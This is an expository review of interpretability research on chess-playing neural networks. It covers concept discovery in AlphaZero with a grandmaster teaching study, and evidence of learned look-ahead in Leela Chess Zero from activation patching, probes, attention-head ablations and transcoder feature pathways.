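In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, the student learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on new ones as a network trained by ordinary self-play did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps. The student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the one trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, and only part of the gain may come from the concept they share.

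The novelty filter looks for concepts that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. The team ran the network on 17,184 positions from each source and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. At the last layer of the trunk, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In the policy head, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The board positions had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so a greater variety of positions doesn't obviously explain the gap.

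To score a concept, the team found the main directions of variation in each set of games and measured how accurately the first $k$ of them could reconstruct the concept's direction. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error at every $k$ it tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters.

The novelty test is biased because it represents both sets of games using a network that learned from its own games, and that network might respond in more varied ways to familiar kinds of positions. A direction that passes the test is less typical of a sample of human games, but human players may still know the concept. Schut and colleagues note that a new concept may be closely related to several known ones, and that their method provides no description in words that could settle whether it is new.

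### The study with four grandmasters

The team then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the surviving concepts. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero's search had found, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The team assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

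| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn to h6, after which the bishop goes to e3 anyway. The only difference is that Black's pawn now stands on h6, where it weakens the king's defences. In one continuation a few turns later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is then better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards. The team interpreted the concept by mapping its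 links to labelled ones, and found connections with White's control of space and with recapturing pieces.

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because these counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice an error of 0.3.

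The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Players who had spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles might also have improved, through practice or by learning what sort of move AlphaZero tends to choose. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that training may have primed the participants to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, though they argue that players at this level already do so. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they call the result a proof of concept. The scoring may have understated the improvement. According to *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes after training but then chose another, which counted as a mistake.

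The study is reasonable but thin evidence that the puzzles for a concept share something that an expert can learn. It reveals less about the network, since the players learned from the search's lines, not from the activations.

### Whether changing a concept changes the move

The team changed the policy head's move by altering the network's activations, but only for themes that humans had labelled. It reports no such test for the concepts it discovered through search.

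In the 2023 preprint, the team first checked the method by confirming that the same kind of optimisation could recover labelled concepts. At the last layer of the trunk, the inequalities held on 99% of held-out cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for the themes in the Strategic Test Suite, a puzzle collection, and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. As few as ten examples were often enough to recover the concept of a piece.

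The team then steered the network by mixing such a direction into the activations $z$:

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the mixture moves away from the original activations, and $\beta$ sets the size of the added direction. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.01, so at $\alpha=0.5$ the added part is only 1% as long as the remaining original activations.

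The Strategic Test Suite has 100 positions for each theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, and a set of accepted moves for each position. The team counted how often the policy head's top move was accepted, with and without the added direction. Amplifying a theme's direction could raise this share, and the improvement was largest for the directions that had done best on held-out positions.

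This goes further than the probes for human-defined concepts because it shows that the policy head's choice depends on activations along these directions. However, the reported comparison is with the unaltered network, not with random directions of the same length. The link between a direction's quality and its effect partly makes up for this missing control. All the positions for a theme also call for moves of that type, so adding the direction might make such moves more likely without any estimate of whether they win. The result would then fit a network built from patterns as well as one that compares values.

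### What the directions say about look-ahead

The directions found through search show that AlphaZero's activations carry information about plans, in that they distinguish positions on a good line from positions on a bad one. But the team ran the network separately on each position along the lines. When the network processed the fifth position, the first five moves were already on the board. Look-ahead would require the network to have and use information about those moves when processing only the starting position.

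The early positions are more suggestive. The preferred line has to score higher from its first move, before most of the plan has been played, on the same direction that separates the later positions. The activations after one move therefore share something with those the finished plan produces. This shared component could represent where the line is heading, but it could also reflect only the current position, since a plan that gains space usually starts with a move that gains a little.

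A direction that tracked winning chances would also pass the test. The search prefers lines largely because the value head rates their positions highly, so such a direction would tend to score the preferred line higher on the planning player's turns. A plain estimate of who is winning probably didn't survive the filters, because it should be equally present in human games and an earlier copy of the network would already have much of it. Directions that combine such an estimate with something more specific could still have survived.

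The teaching experiment can also be interpreted in more than one way. The student received only positions and the full network's move probabilities, with no continuations, and it still chose better moves in new positions. It may have learned to recognise the situations in which a certain kind of move works, as the pattern-based account would predict. Training may instead have strengthened an ability to look ahead that the student already had, and its test scores would look the same in either case.

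Amplifying one of the discovered directions at the starting position would show whether it makes the policy head more likely to begin the plan. Even if it did, the network might be representing only a feature of the current position that favours the plan, not the later moves. Distinguishing the two requires changing the network's representation of a particular future move within a single pass, as Jenner and colleagues attempted in Leela.

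## Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero's policy network

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's network for look-ahead on 22,500 puzzles, using one forward pass per position and no search. In their running example, Black's pawn takes the knight on g6, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

### Where the network keeps a move

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models, but its inputs are the 64 squares of the board instead of words. It has 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Each layer has attention heads and a small network that processes every square separately.

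The policy head scores a move using only the trunk's final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, which Jenner and colleagues call the target square. If $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the activations on these two squares, the score is

$$\text{score}(s\to t) = f(h_s)^{\top}g(h_t)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small networks that each output 768 numbers. To score the knight move, the policy head reads the knight's current square and g6, but not h4. Information on h4 can affect this score only if earlier layers carry it elsewhere, and the attention heads are the main route. (A module called smolgen, which is peculiar to Leela, also adjusts how much squares attend to each other, using the activations of the whole board.) Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers keep information about a future move in the same place, on the squares that the move involves.

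This version of Leela learned from search data produced by an earlier version, so its policy head still learned to match the results of a search. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game, so Jenner and colleagues would have had to invent a history for every position they altered. In some positions the output also depended strongly on the history, for reasons they couldn't identify. They therefore made one change to the network, training it a little further until it gave the same answers with or without the earlier positions. The resulting network was as strong as the original.

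### Puzzles that a smaller network fails

The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a listed principal variation of at least three moves. Many are easy to solve by recognising a common pattern, so the team compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a Leela network with only 390,000 weights, about 280 times fewer. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

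| Moves in the principal variation | Network | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| Every move by the player to move first | Little Demon 2 | At most 10% |
| Every move by the player to move first | Leela | At least 50% |
| The opponent's reply | Little Demon 2 | At least 50% |

Only 2.5% of the puzzles met all three conditions. Requiring Leela to solve the puzzle gives the researchers a known line to look for, since Leela may be following any of many wrong lines when it fails. The condition on the reply keeps the third move predictable, because a player's next move often depends on the opponent's reply. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at sample puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results.

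In a post about work with colleagues, Jenner writes that their first experiments, on ordinary tactics puzzles, gave noisy and often small effects. The results became cleaner once the team dropped the puzzles that a small network could solve. This suggests that Leela relies less on the mechanisms described below when a puzzle is easy, and may solve many easy puzzles by simpler means.

The comparison with Little Demon 2 may also have kept some puzzles because they depend on long-range lines, such as a rook's path along a file, and not because they require looking ahead. Little Demon 2 is a convolutional network, like AlphaZero's, while Leela's attention heads can connect distant squares in a single layer.

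### Small changes that ruin the winning move

Activation patching needs an altered copy of each puzzle. The team generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate if the change pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log-odds for the same move by no more than 0.2. This excluded changes that obviously spoil the winning move, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks its destination square. The team also dropped changes that made the position much better according to Leela's value head, since these often offer a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, it took the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

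In the knight puzzle, the altered copy differs at h6. A piece on that square would block the mate because it would stand between the rook on h4 and Black's king. The knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still take it, but the sacrifice no longer works.

### The square where the rook will land

The team patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log-odds of the winning move fell. In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect changes with depth. In an early layer it is h6, because the two inputs differ there. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers it is g6, which the policy head reads directly.

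The average over all puzzles shows the same pattern. The large effects of the altered square and the first move's target square are expected from how the network receives its input and produces its output. The effect of the third move's target square is more interesting, because the policy head can score the first move without it. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88 (± 0.04), which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

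For comparison, the team averaged the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. At layer 10 this average was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the square with the largest effect is chosen separately for each puzzle, while the third move's target is fixed in advance.

The squares of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the first move look any worse. They also don't know why the information is mostly on the squares where pieces land rather than those they leave.

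The effect varies widely between puzzles, which the average doesn't show. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect at all, even after the filtering. He had looked at some of these and thought he could explain each one, but said this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. Where there is an effect, it is often large, with the winning move's probability falling from 50% or 60% to around 10%.

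Patching shows that Leela's choice depends on information stored on h4, but not what that information represents. It could represent that a rook on h4 would give mate, or only that the file above h4 is clear. A commenter on Jenner's post objected that a network that had learned rules for particular multi-move patterns would need the same information.

### One attention entry in head L12H12

The information on h4 can affect the knight move only if something carries it to the squares that the policy head reads. The team looked for the carrier by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359 heads.

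L12H12 has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues found that the entry controlling how much information the first move's target square takes from the third move's target square was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of all. In the knight puzzle, this entry controls how much g6 takes from h4. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although this happens within a single forward pass.

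Setting this one entry to zero, with the rest of the network unchanged, lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect, so the drop doesn't come simply from disturbing the head.

This is strong evidence that the connection matters in the puzzles where the effect is large. In almost nine out of ten puzzles the loss was smaller than 1.5, and the information may reach the first move's squares by other routes. Jenner and colleagues expect other heads to play a similar role. The timing fits the patching results, in which the third move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target becomes more important after layer 12.

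### Piece-movement heads

Whether the rook is useful on h4 depends on what it could do from there. The team looked at attention patterns in random positions and found heads that connect squares in the way a particular piece moves. A knight head, for example, draws mainly on squares that are a knight's move away. Of the network's 360 heads, the team counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads (78 in total), spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

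The team classified the heads by hand and left out pawns, kings and queens. Pawns move differently when they capture, and separate heads seem to handle captures and other moves. King heads were hard to study because few puzzles begin with a king move. The team found at most a handful of queen heads and suspects that the network combines rook and bishop heads for the queen. The network doesn't have to learn these geometric relations from scratch, because its input marks, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach in one move.

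Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network uses these heads partly to work out the consequences of future moves. To test this, they blocked the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads matching the piece that makes that move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking every entry in the rook heads through which another square draws on h4, except the connection between h4 and d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but would have trouble using what the rook does there.

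The knight puzzle only illustrates the method, because its line ends with mate on the third move. The experiment used puzzles whose lines continue past that move.

The log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Two controls, blocking the same square in the heads for other piece types and blocking a random square, had little effect. The first control is more informative. If the third move's target square mattered only because it was busy, blocking it in the bishop heads should also lower the winning move's log-odds when a rook makes the third move.

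The effect is far more common than the one in L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger. For a rook move, it sets about 1,800 entries to zero, compared with one for L12H12. The piece-movement heads also have ordinary uses, such as finding which pieces are currently under attack. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that these heads probably serve many functions unrelated to look-ahead, and that many heads involved in look-ahead probably don't specialise in one type of piece.

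### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions depend on where information sits and what it affects. To test whether the activations also specify the third move, the team trained a probe with the same structure as an attention head. It receives the first move's target square $t_1$, which Leela's own policy output provides, and gives a probability to every square $y$ as the target $t_3$ of the third move:

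$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of 768 activations on square $y$ after a given layer, and $h_{t_1}$ is the list on the first move's target. $U$ and $V$ are learned 32-by-768 tables of numbers, and $c$ is a learned constant. The probe is "bilinear", meaning it multiplies the activations on one square by those on another. The softmax function turns the resulting 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In an invented example, if h4 scored 6, another square 3 and the other 62 squares 0, the probe would give h4 a probability of 83% and the second square 4%.

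A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from, given where it lands:

$$\Pr(s_3=y\mid t_3)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U'^{\top}V'\,h_{t_3}+c'\right)$$

In the knight puzzle, the first probe should go from g6 to h4 and the second from h4 to d4.

The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy at predicting the third move's target square mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even random weights allow some prediction. The 77-point gap between the two networks must come from what Leela learned. The abstract reports 92% accuracy for the optimal move two turns ahead, but the plotted results are for the square where the piece lands.

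The figure applies only to predictable lines. The filters keep only positions where Leela gives the third move at least 50% probability once it gets there, and where the opponent's reply is easy to find. A probe could not do this well in positions with several plausible continuations, whatever the network represents. A comparison with a weaker trained network would also have been informative, since any trained chess network will have activations that make good moves easier for a probe to find.

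Jenner told Filan that he would be "pretty worried" about claims regarding the mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. He considers the interventions more robust, but less obviously evidence of look-ahead.

### What the conference version adds on the value head

In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Jenner and colleagues covered only the policy head and called their findings "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead. In the conference abstract, they refer to Leela's "policy and value network" and call the findings "clear evidence". The wider wording is based on a new appendix, which repeats the patching and ablation experiments but measures changes in the value head's estimate of the log-odds of a win. The probes read only the trunk, so there is no separate version for the value head.

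The results for the value head were similar to those for the policy head. Patching the third move's target square lowered the estimated chance of winning, and so did the ablations in L12H12 and the piece-movement heads. Jenner and colleagues report that ablating L12H12 reduced the log-odds of a win by 0.49, which would lower an estimate of 50% to 38%, and that L12H12 matters as much for the value head as for the policy head. The one new finding was that L14H3, an attention head in the last layer, seems very important for the value head. They had expected the overlap because the policy and value heads are both small and draw on the same trunk.

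Information about the third move affects both Leela's choice of move and its estimate of who is winning. But the experiment can't show that the estimate determines the choice. A puzzle position is winning only because of one move, so anything that hides the point of that move should lower both the estimate and the move's probability. A network that detected the mate and passed this information to each head separately would give the same results as one that estimated the winning chance of each move and picked the highest.

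In an unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan, the team set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. When the researchers intervened on one of the two moves, the value head's estimate stayed high. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner thought this looked like a logical "or", or like taking a maximum, which is how a search would combine alternatives. The team never ran the test at scale, because such puzzles are hard to find automatically. A network could also produce this result without search, by recognising either of two mating patterns. The test measured only the value head's output, not whether the policy head switched to the other move.

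In a post on his and his colleagues' work, Jenner considers whether Leela is really "trying" to win or is pursuing some other objective that usually coincides with winning. He doesn't think their results would distinguish these possibilities. He also notes that Leela could search without representing the objective of winning anywhere.

### Which positions the results cover

Filtering raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. This overlap mostly occurs because a player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the knight puzzle, where the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6. Sacrifices are probably overrepresented in the filtered set because the small network finds them difficult.

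In the other 17% of puzzles (about 3,800), where the first two moves have different target squares, most experiments found the same pattern but with noticeably weaker effects. The exception was L12H12, where setting the single entry to zero did less damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero, so the head may do something else in these puzzles. Patching the whole head also had a much smaller effect. The team checked whether L12H12 moves information to the second move's target instead, but blocking that connection had an even smaller effect.

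The averages therefore mostly describe how Leela handles sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be "inherently 'more interesting' for Leela", or that some of the components they found specialise in them. The evidence for L12H12 in particular doesn't support claims about tactics in general.

The results cover only puzzles that Leela solves, so they can't show whether the network also looks ahead when it fails and follows a wrong line. They include no quiet positions either. Jenner's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and he points out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones.

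The team followed only one line of play in each tactical position, so it calls its finding look-ahead rather than search, which would compare several lines. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does compare lines, but notes that a network could instead examine one promising line and, if that failed, fall back on a safe move chosen by a rule of thumb. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later reported evidence of alternative lines and of information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

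### Breaking a plan and replacing it

All the interventions in Leela make the winning move less likely. The evidence for look-ahead would be more convincing if changing the future move that the network represents made it choose a different first move to match. Jenner told Filan that the team has no such result. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but random changes did about as much harm.

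Researchers have found and altered plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box off it or step onto it. They then added the probes' directions to the activations in levels with a short route and a long one. In the network's last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along it in 80.6%, against 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions, whose results varied widely. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar network stores its plan in individual activations, so no probe is needed to read it. Clearing what the 59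 groups of activations that hold the plan had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other groups. They argue that these activations also work as a learned estimate of value, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it and the strongest path suppresses its rivals. The estimate doesn't count steps, even though training deducted 0.1 points per step. The network tends to take short routes because they connect to a target sooner. Sokoban has no opponent, and these networks carry activations over from one step to the next and run their layers three times per step, which gives them more opportunity to build a plan than Leela has in a single pass.

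## How many moves ahead and how many lines Leela considers

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play as far as its third move. They did not establish how much further Leela looks ahead, or whether it handles more than one line at a time. Diogo Cruz investigated both questions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using the same network and methods (patching, probes and ablation).

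### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Sacrifices had given much stronger results than other puzzles, so Cruz first sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination square. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for one move's destination square, and squares are numbered in the order they first appear. The knight puzzle (g6, g6, h4) has the label 112. The label is 123 if the first three moves land on different squares, and 122 if the opponent's reply goes to a new square and the player captures there.

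The labels leave out the squares that pieces move from, because patching them had a negligible effect. Cruz also skipped groups of 50 puzzles or fewer, so some patterns are missing, especially among the longer lines.

For lines of three and five moves, Cruz reused the earlier set of about 22,000 puzzles. Seven-move lines are rarer, so Cruz loosened the filters to get 2,200 of them. Cruz accepted puzzles where the small comparison network gave the winning move a probability of up to 20%, and no longer required the opponent's reply to be easy to find. The seventh-move results therefore come from easier and less forced puzzles than those used for the shorter lines.

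### The fifth and seventh moves

In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the square where the fifth move lands lowered the log-odds of the winning first move. The size of the drop depended on the third and fourth moves.

| Example | What happens in the last three moves | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
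| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves to a square and the player captures there | Barely visible |

The third move's effects follow the same order, with 112 highest, then 123, then 122. For the seventh move, 112 and 123 have about the same effect, so the order holds only partly. Cruz plots these effects but does not tabulate averages, so the comparison between depths relies mostly on rank. The seventh move's effect is small in most groups, and Cruz thinks that move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

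The probes agree. In the group 1123456, their accuracy falls with each further move, and for the seventh it is only slightly higher than on a network with random weights. The fifth move is therefore the furthest with solid evidence, and only for some kinds of line.

The evidence is still weak for the opponent's moves, the second and fourth. When no other move shared the square, patching the fourth move's square had no more direct effect than patching the second's. Probes could read both moves, but they read the fourth less accurately than the player's own fifth. A search would need the opponent's reply to know what the player can do next. The network may use the reply indirectly, in ways that patching one square at a time doesn't detect, or it may skip to the player's own follow-up.

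### Heads that carry later moves

Attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Patching the whole head lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 0.73 in the 112 group, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 33%. This was the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. In 11223, and more weakly in 11234, the head also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. In three groups of seven-move puzzles, it does the same from the seventh move's square, but the effect is small.

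Cruz infers that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line, whether at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Look-ahead over several turns would need a reusable mechanism of this kind. But the head could also have learned to respond to one geometric theme, a sacrifice with a follow-up, that happens to apply at several depths. The rule also has exceptions, such as the group 12334, where it predicts that information should come mainly from the fifth move's square but the head draws on the third move's.

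Four other heads had the largest effects after L12H12:

| Head | Where it matters | What ablating its attention entries shows |
|---|---|---|
| L12H17 | Five-move lines that open with a sacrifice, especially when the fifth move returns to the first square | Carries information from the third move's square to the first move's |
| L13H3 | Five-move lines that open with a sacrifice, when the fourth move shares a square with the third or fifth | The same, but more weakly |
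| L11H10 and L11H13 | Lines with repeated captures on one square | Very little, so their role is unclear |

L12H12 matters more in lines that end in mate, and L12H17 matters more in other lines. As the table shows, much of this evidence still comes from sacrifices. No single head had a strong effect in groups 122 and 123, or in longer ones such as 12234. In those puzzles, several components may each contribute to the solution, or the network may use another method.

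### Two lines in one pass

To look for a second line, Cruz used positions where Leela gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to every later move in both lines. The main line could not end in mate, and the two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4.06 million puzzles qualified. For patching, Cruz chose altered boards that spoil both lines.

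For two candidate lines, A and B, patching the square of B's third move often raised the log-odds of A's first move, and patching the square of A's third move often raised the log-odds of B's first move. So information about where each line leads affects the choice between them within a single forward pass.

The experiment is good evidence that Leela represents a follow-up for each line and that each follow-up supports its own first move, but it doesn't show that the network compares the lines. The only comparison needed to explain the result happens at the output, where the policy head turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Lowering B's score therefore raises A's probability even if A's score stays the same. For example, suppose A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, A rises to 63%.

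The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz plots. The effects are weaker than with a single line and seem clearest in the groups where L12H12 is active.

That head kept the two lines separate, moving information from each line's third move to the same line's first move. It did so for the principal variation even in puzzles where Leela preferred another move. This partly fills a gap in the earlier experiments, which covered only puzzles that Leela solves. In a few handmade puzzles where either of two first moves forces mate, the head also connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Leela didn't always choose a mating move in these puzzles, and Cruz notes that such positions may never have appeared in its training.

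Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

### Splitting a later Leela network into features

Patching tests one square or one head at a time. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break a whole network into parts people can interpret. They used BT4, a later Leela network with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 numbers for each square. Without search, it solved 99.6% of a sample of mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five, which take nine moves counting both sides. These scores measure strength more than depth of look-ahead, because a network can recognise the start of a long mating attack without representing its end.

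Single activations are hard to interpret because a network represents many more properties than it has numbers, so each number plays a part in several of them. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by training substitutes for the two parts of every layer. A transcoder stands in for the small network that processes each square separately. It computes 16,384 candidate features for a square, keeps the 30 largest and sets the others to zero:

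$$z = \operatorname{Top}_{30}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the list of input activations, $z$ holds the features, and $\hat y$ approximates the small network's output. $W_E$, $W_D$, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned. Because so few features can be active at once, training tends to give each a narrower meaning. For example, one feature fires only on enemy knights.

Low-rank sparse attention does the same for attention by replacing a layer's 32 heads with 16,384 much simpler ones, again with 30 active on each square. Each simple head collects a single number from the other squares and writes it in one fixed direction, so researchers can see which squares contributed and how much.

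Three chess players rated how consistently features fired on the same kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's original units 2.05. The transcoder and attention substitutes account for over 60% of the variation in the original outputs at every layer, but they don't capture all of the computation. The fit for attention in the middle layers is among the worst.

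### Building a reasoning pathway

A "reasoning pathway" is a map of the features that affect one move in one position. To build it, Lin and colleagues change the activations $h$ of the real network by adding a multiple of one feature:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, W$$

where $a$ is how strongly the feature fires and $W$ is its direction. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution. They do this for every active feature in turn, record how far the move's probability changes, and in their main example keep the 200 features with the largest effects. Then they take these in pairs, remove the earlier feature and measure how much the later one's activation changes. If it changes by more than 10%, they draw a link between the two.

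A pathway therefore records measured effects on the network's output. The names of its features are interpretations. The team checked some of them by writing a rule for when each feature should fire and counting how often it did.

### A mate in one that gets 28.8%

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn's capture of the knight on g7, which is also check. It gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Failures like this are rare on mate-in-one puzzles.

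The mate works because White's bishop on d3 guards h7 and because Black's rook on f7 can't reach h7 past the knight on g7. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts:

- Three attention features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%, a drop of 0.28 in log-odds. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this pushes the activations beyond mere removal, so it is harder to interpret.
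- Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its row. It fires on g7 and not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered the mating move to 9.3%, a drop of 1.37.

The bishop's diagonal and the blocked rook are good examples of information the network uses to choose a move, but neither involves a future position, because both are visible on the current board.

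White's own pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but taking it off the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and removing the feature that detects it had almost the same effect (90.6%). Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes the network overrate its defensive position, partly because the pawn seems to protect White's queen on h3. Their follow-up tests support only a small part of this explanation. Strongly suppressing a feature linked to a protected queen raised the mating move's probability by 3.6 points, while removing the pawn detector raised it by 62 points.

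If a network chose moves by accurately estimating each one's chance of winning, an irrelevant pawn should not keep it from choosing mate. The example fits better with a sum of many learned considerations, some of which produce errors. But this is only one position, and if the pawn capture on g7 also wins by force, a network with accurate estimates would have no reason to prefer the quicker win.

Other examples do involve later moves. In one, a knight sacrifice on g6 is followed by mate with a rook on h4, the same idea as in the knight puzzle. Features for a rook attack are active on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carries this information to g6. This supports the earlier finding with a different network and a method that didn't pick out h4 in advance. In another example, a middlegame position, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage.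 Lin and colleagues interpret its pathway as including a later queen check on f7 and a likely reply by Black, which may be evidence of look-ahead outside forced mates.

### Whether candidate moves share features

To see whether the network works on several moves in parallel, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of its two most probable moves. *Path overlap* takes the 100 most influential features for each move and divides the number they share by the number in either set:

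| Positions | Path overlap |
|---|---|
| Top move leads by more than 80 percentage points | 1.63% |
| All positions | 7.05% |
| Top move leads by less than 20 points | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7% means that about 13 of each move's 100 features also matter for the other move. *Path cohesion* is the average proportion by which removing an earlier feature changes a later one in the same pathway. *Path coupling* is the same average for pairs with one feature in each pathway. In positions with a clear top move, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group of positions.

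Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The results suggest that the network builds up support for each candidate move mostly separately, as in Cruz's experiments with two lines. But the policy head scores a move from the squares where it starts and ends, and the important features gather on those squares in the late layers, so two moves with different squares would depend on different features even in a network that only matched patterns. Low coupling also gives little sign that the trunk compares candidates before the output.

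### Features that track the value estimate

Two transcoder features in the last layer follow the network's estimate of who is winning, on the scale from −1 to +1. Lin and colleagues tested each against a simple rule:

| Feature | Should fire on every square when | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | The predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | The predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

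Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of the rule's cases in which the feature fires. The high-value feature is therefore a fairly reliable sign of a winning position, but many winning positions don't activate it.

These two features could be "winning" signals, but Lin and colleagues don't report changing either one to see whether the move changes. Such features are expected, because the value head reads the last layer. A signal that is the same on every square also can't by itself give the policy head enough information to rank two moves.

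The last layer also has a feature that fires on the destination square of the network's top move, with 99.2% precision. It indicates which move the network prefers, not how likely that move is to win.

### Which attention layers do the work

The older Leela network has 15 layers, numbered from 0, and the heads that carry information about future moves are in layers 11 to 13. Two studies of related networks suggest that a head's role can change with the kind of position and the strength of play.

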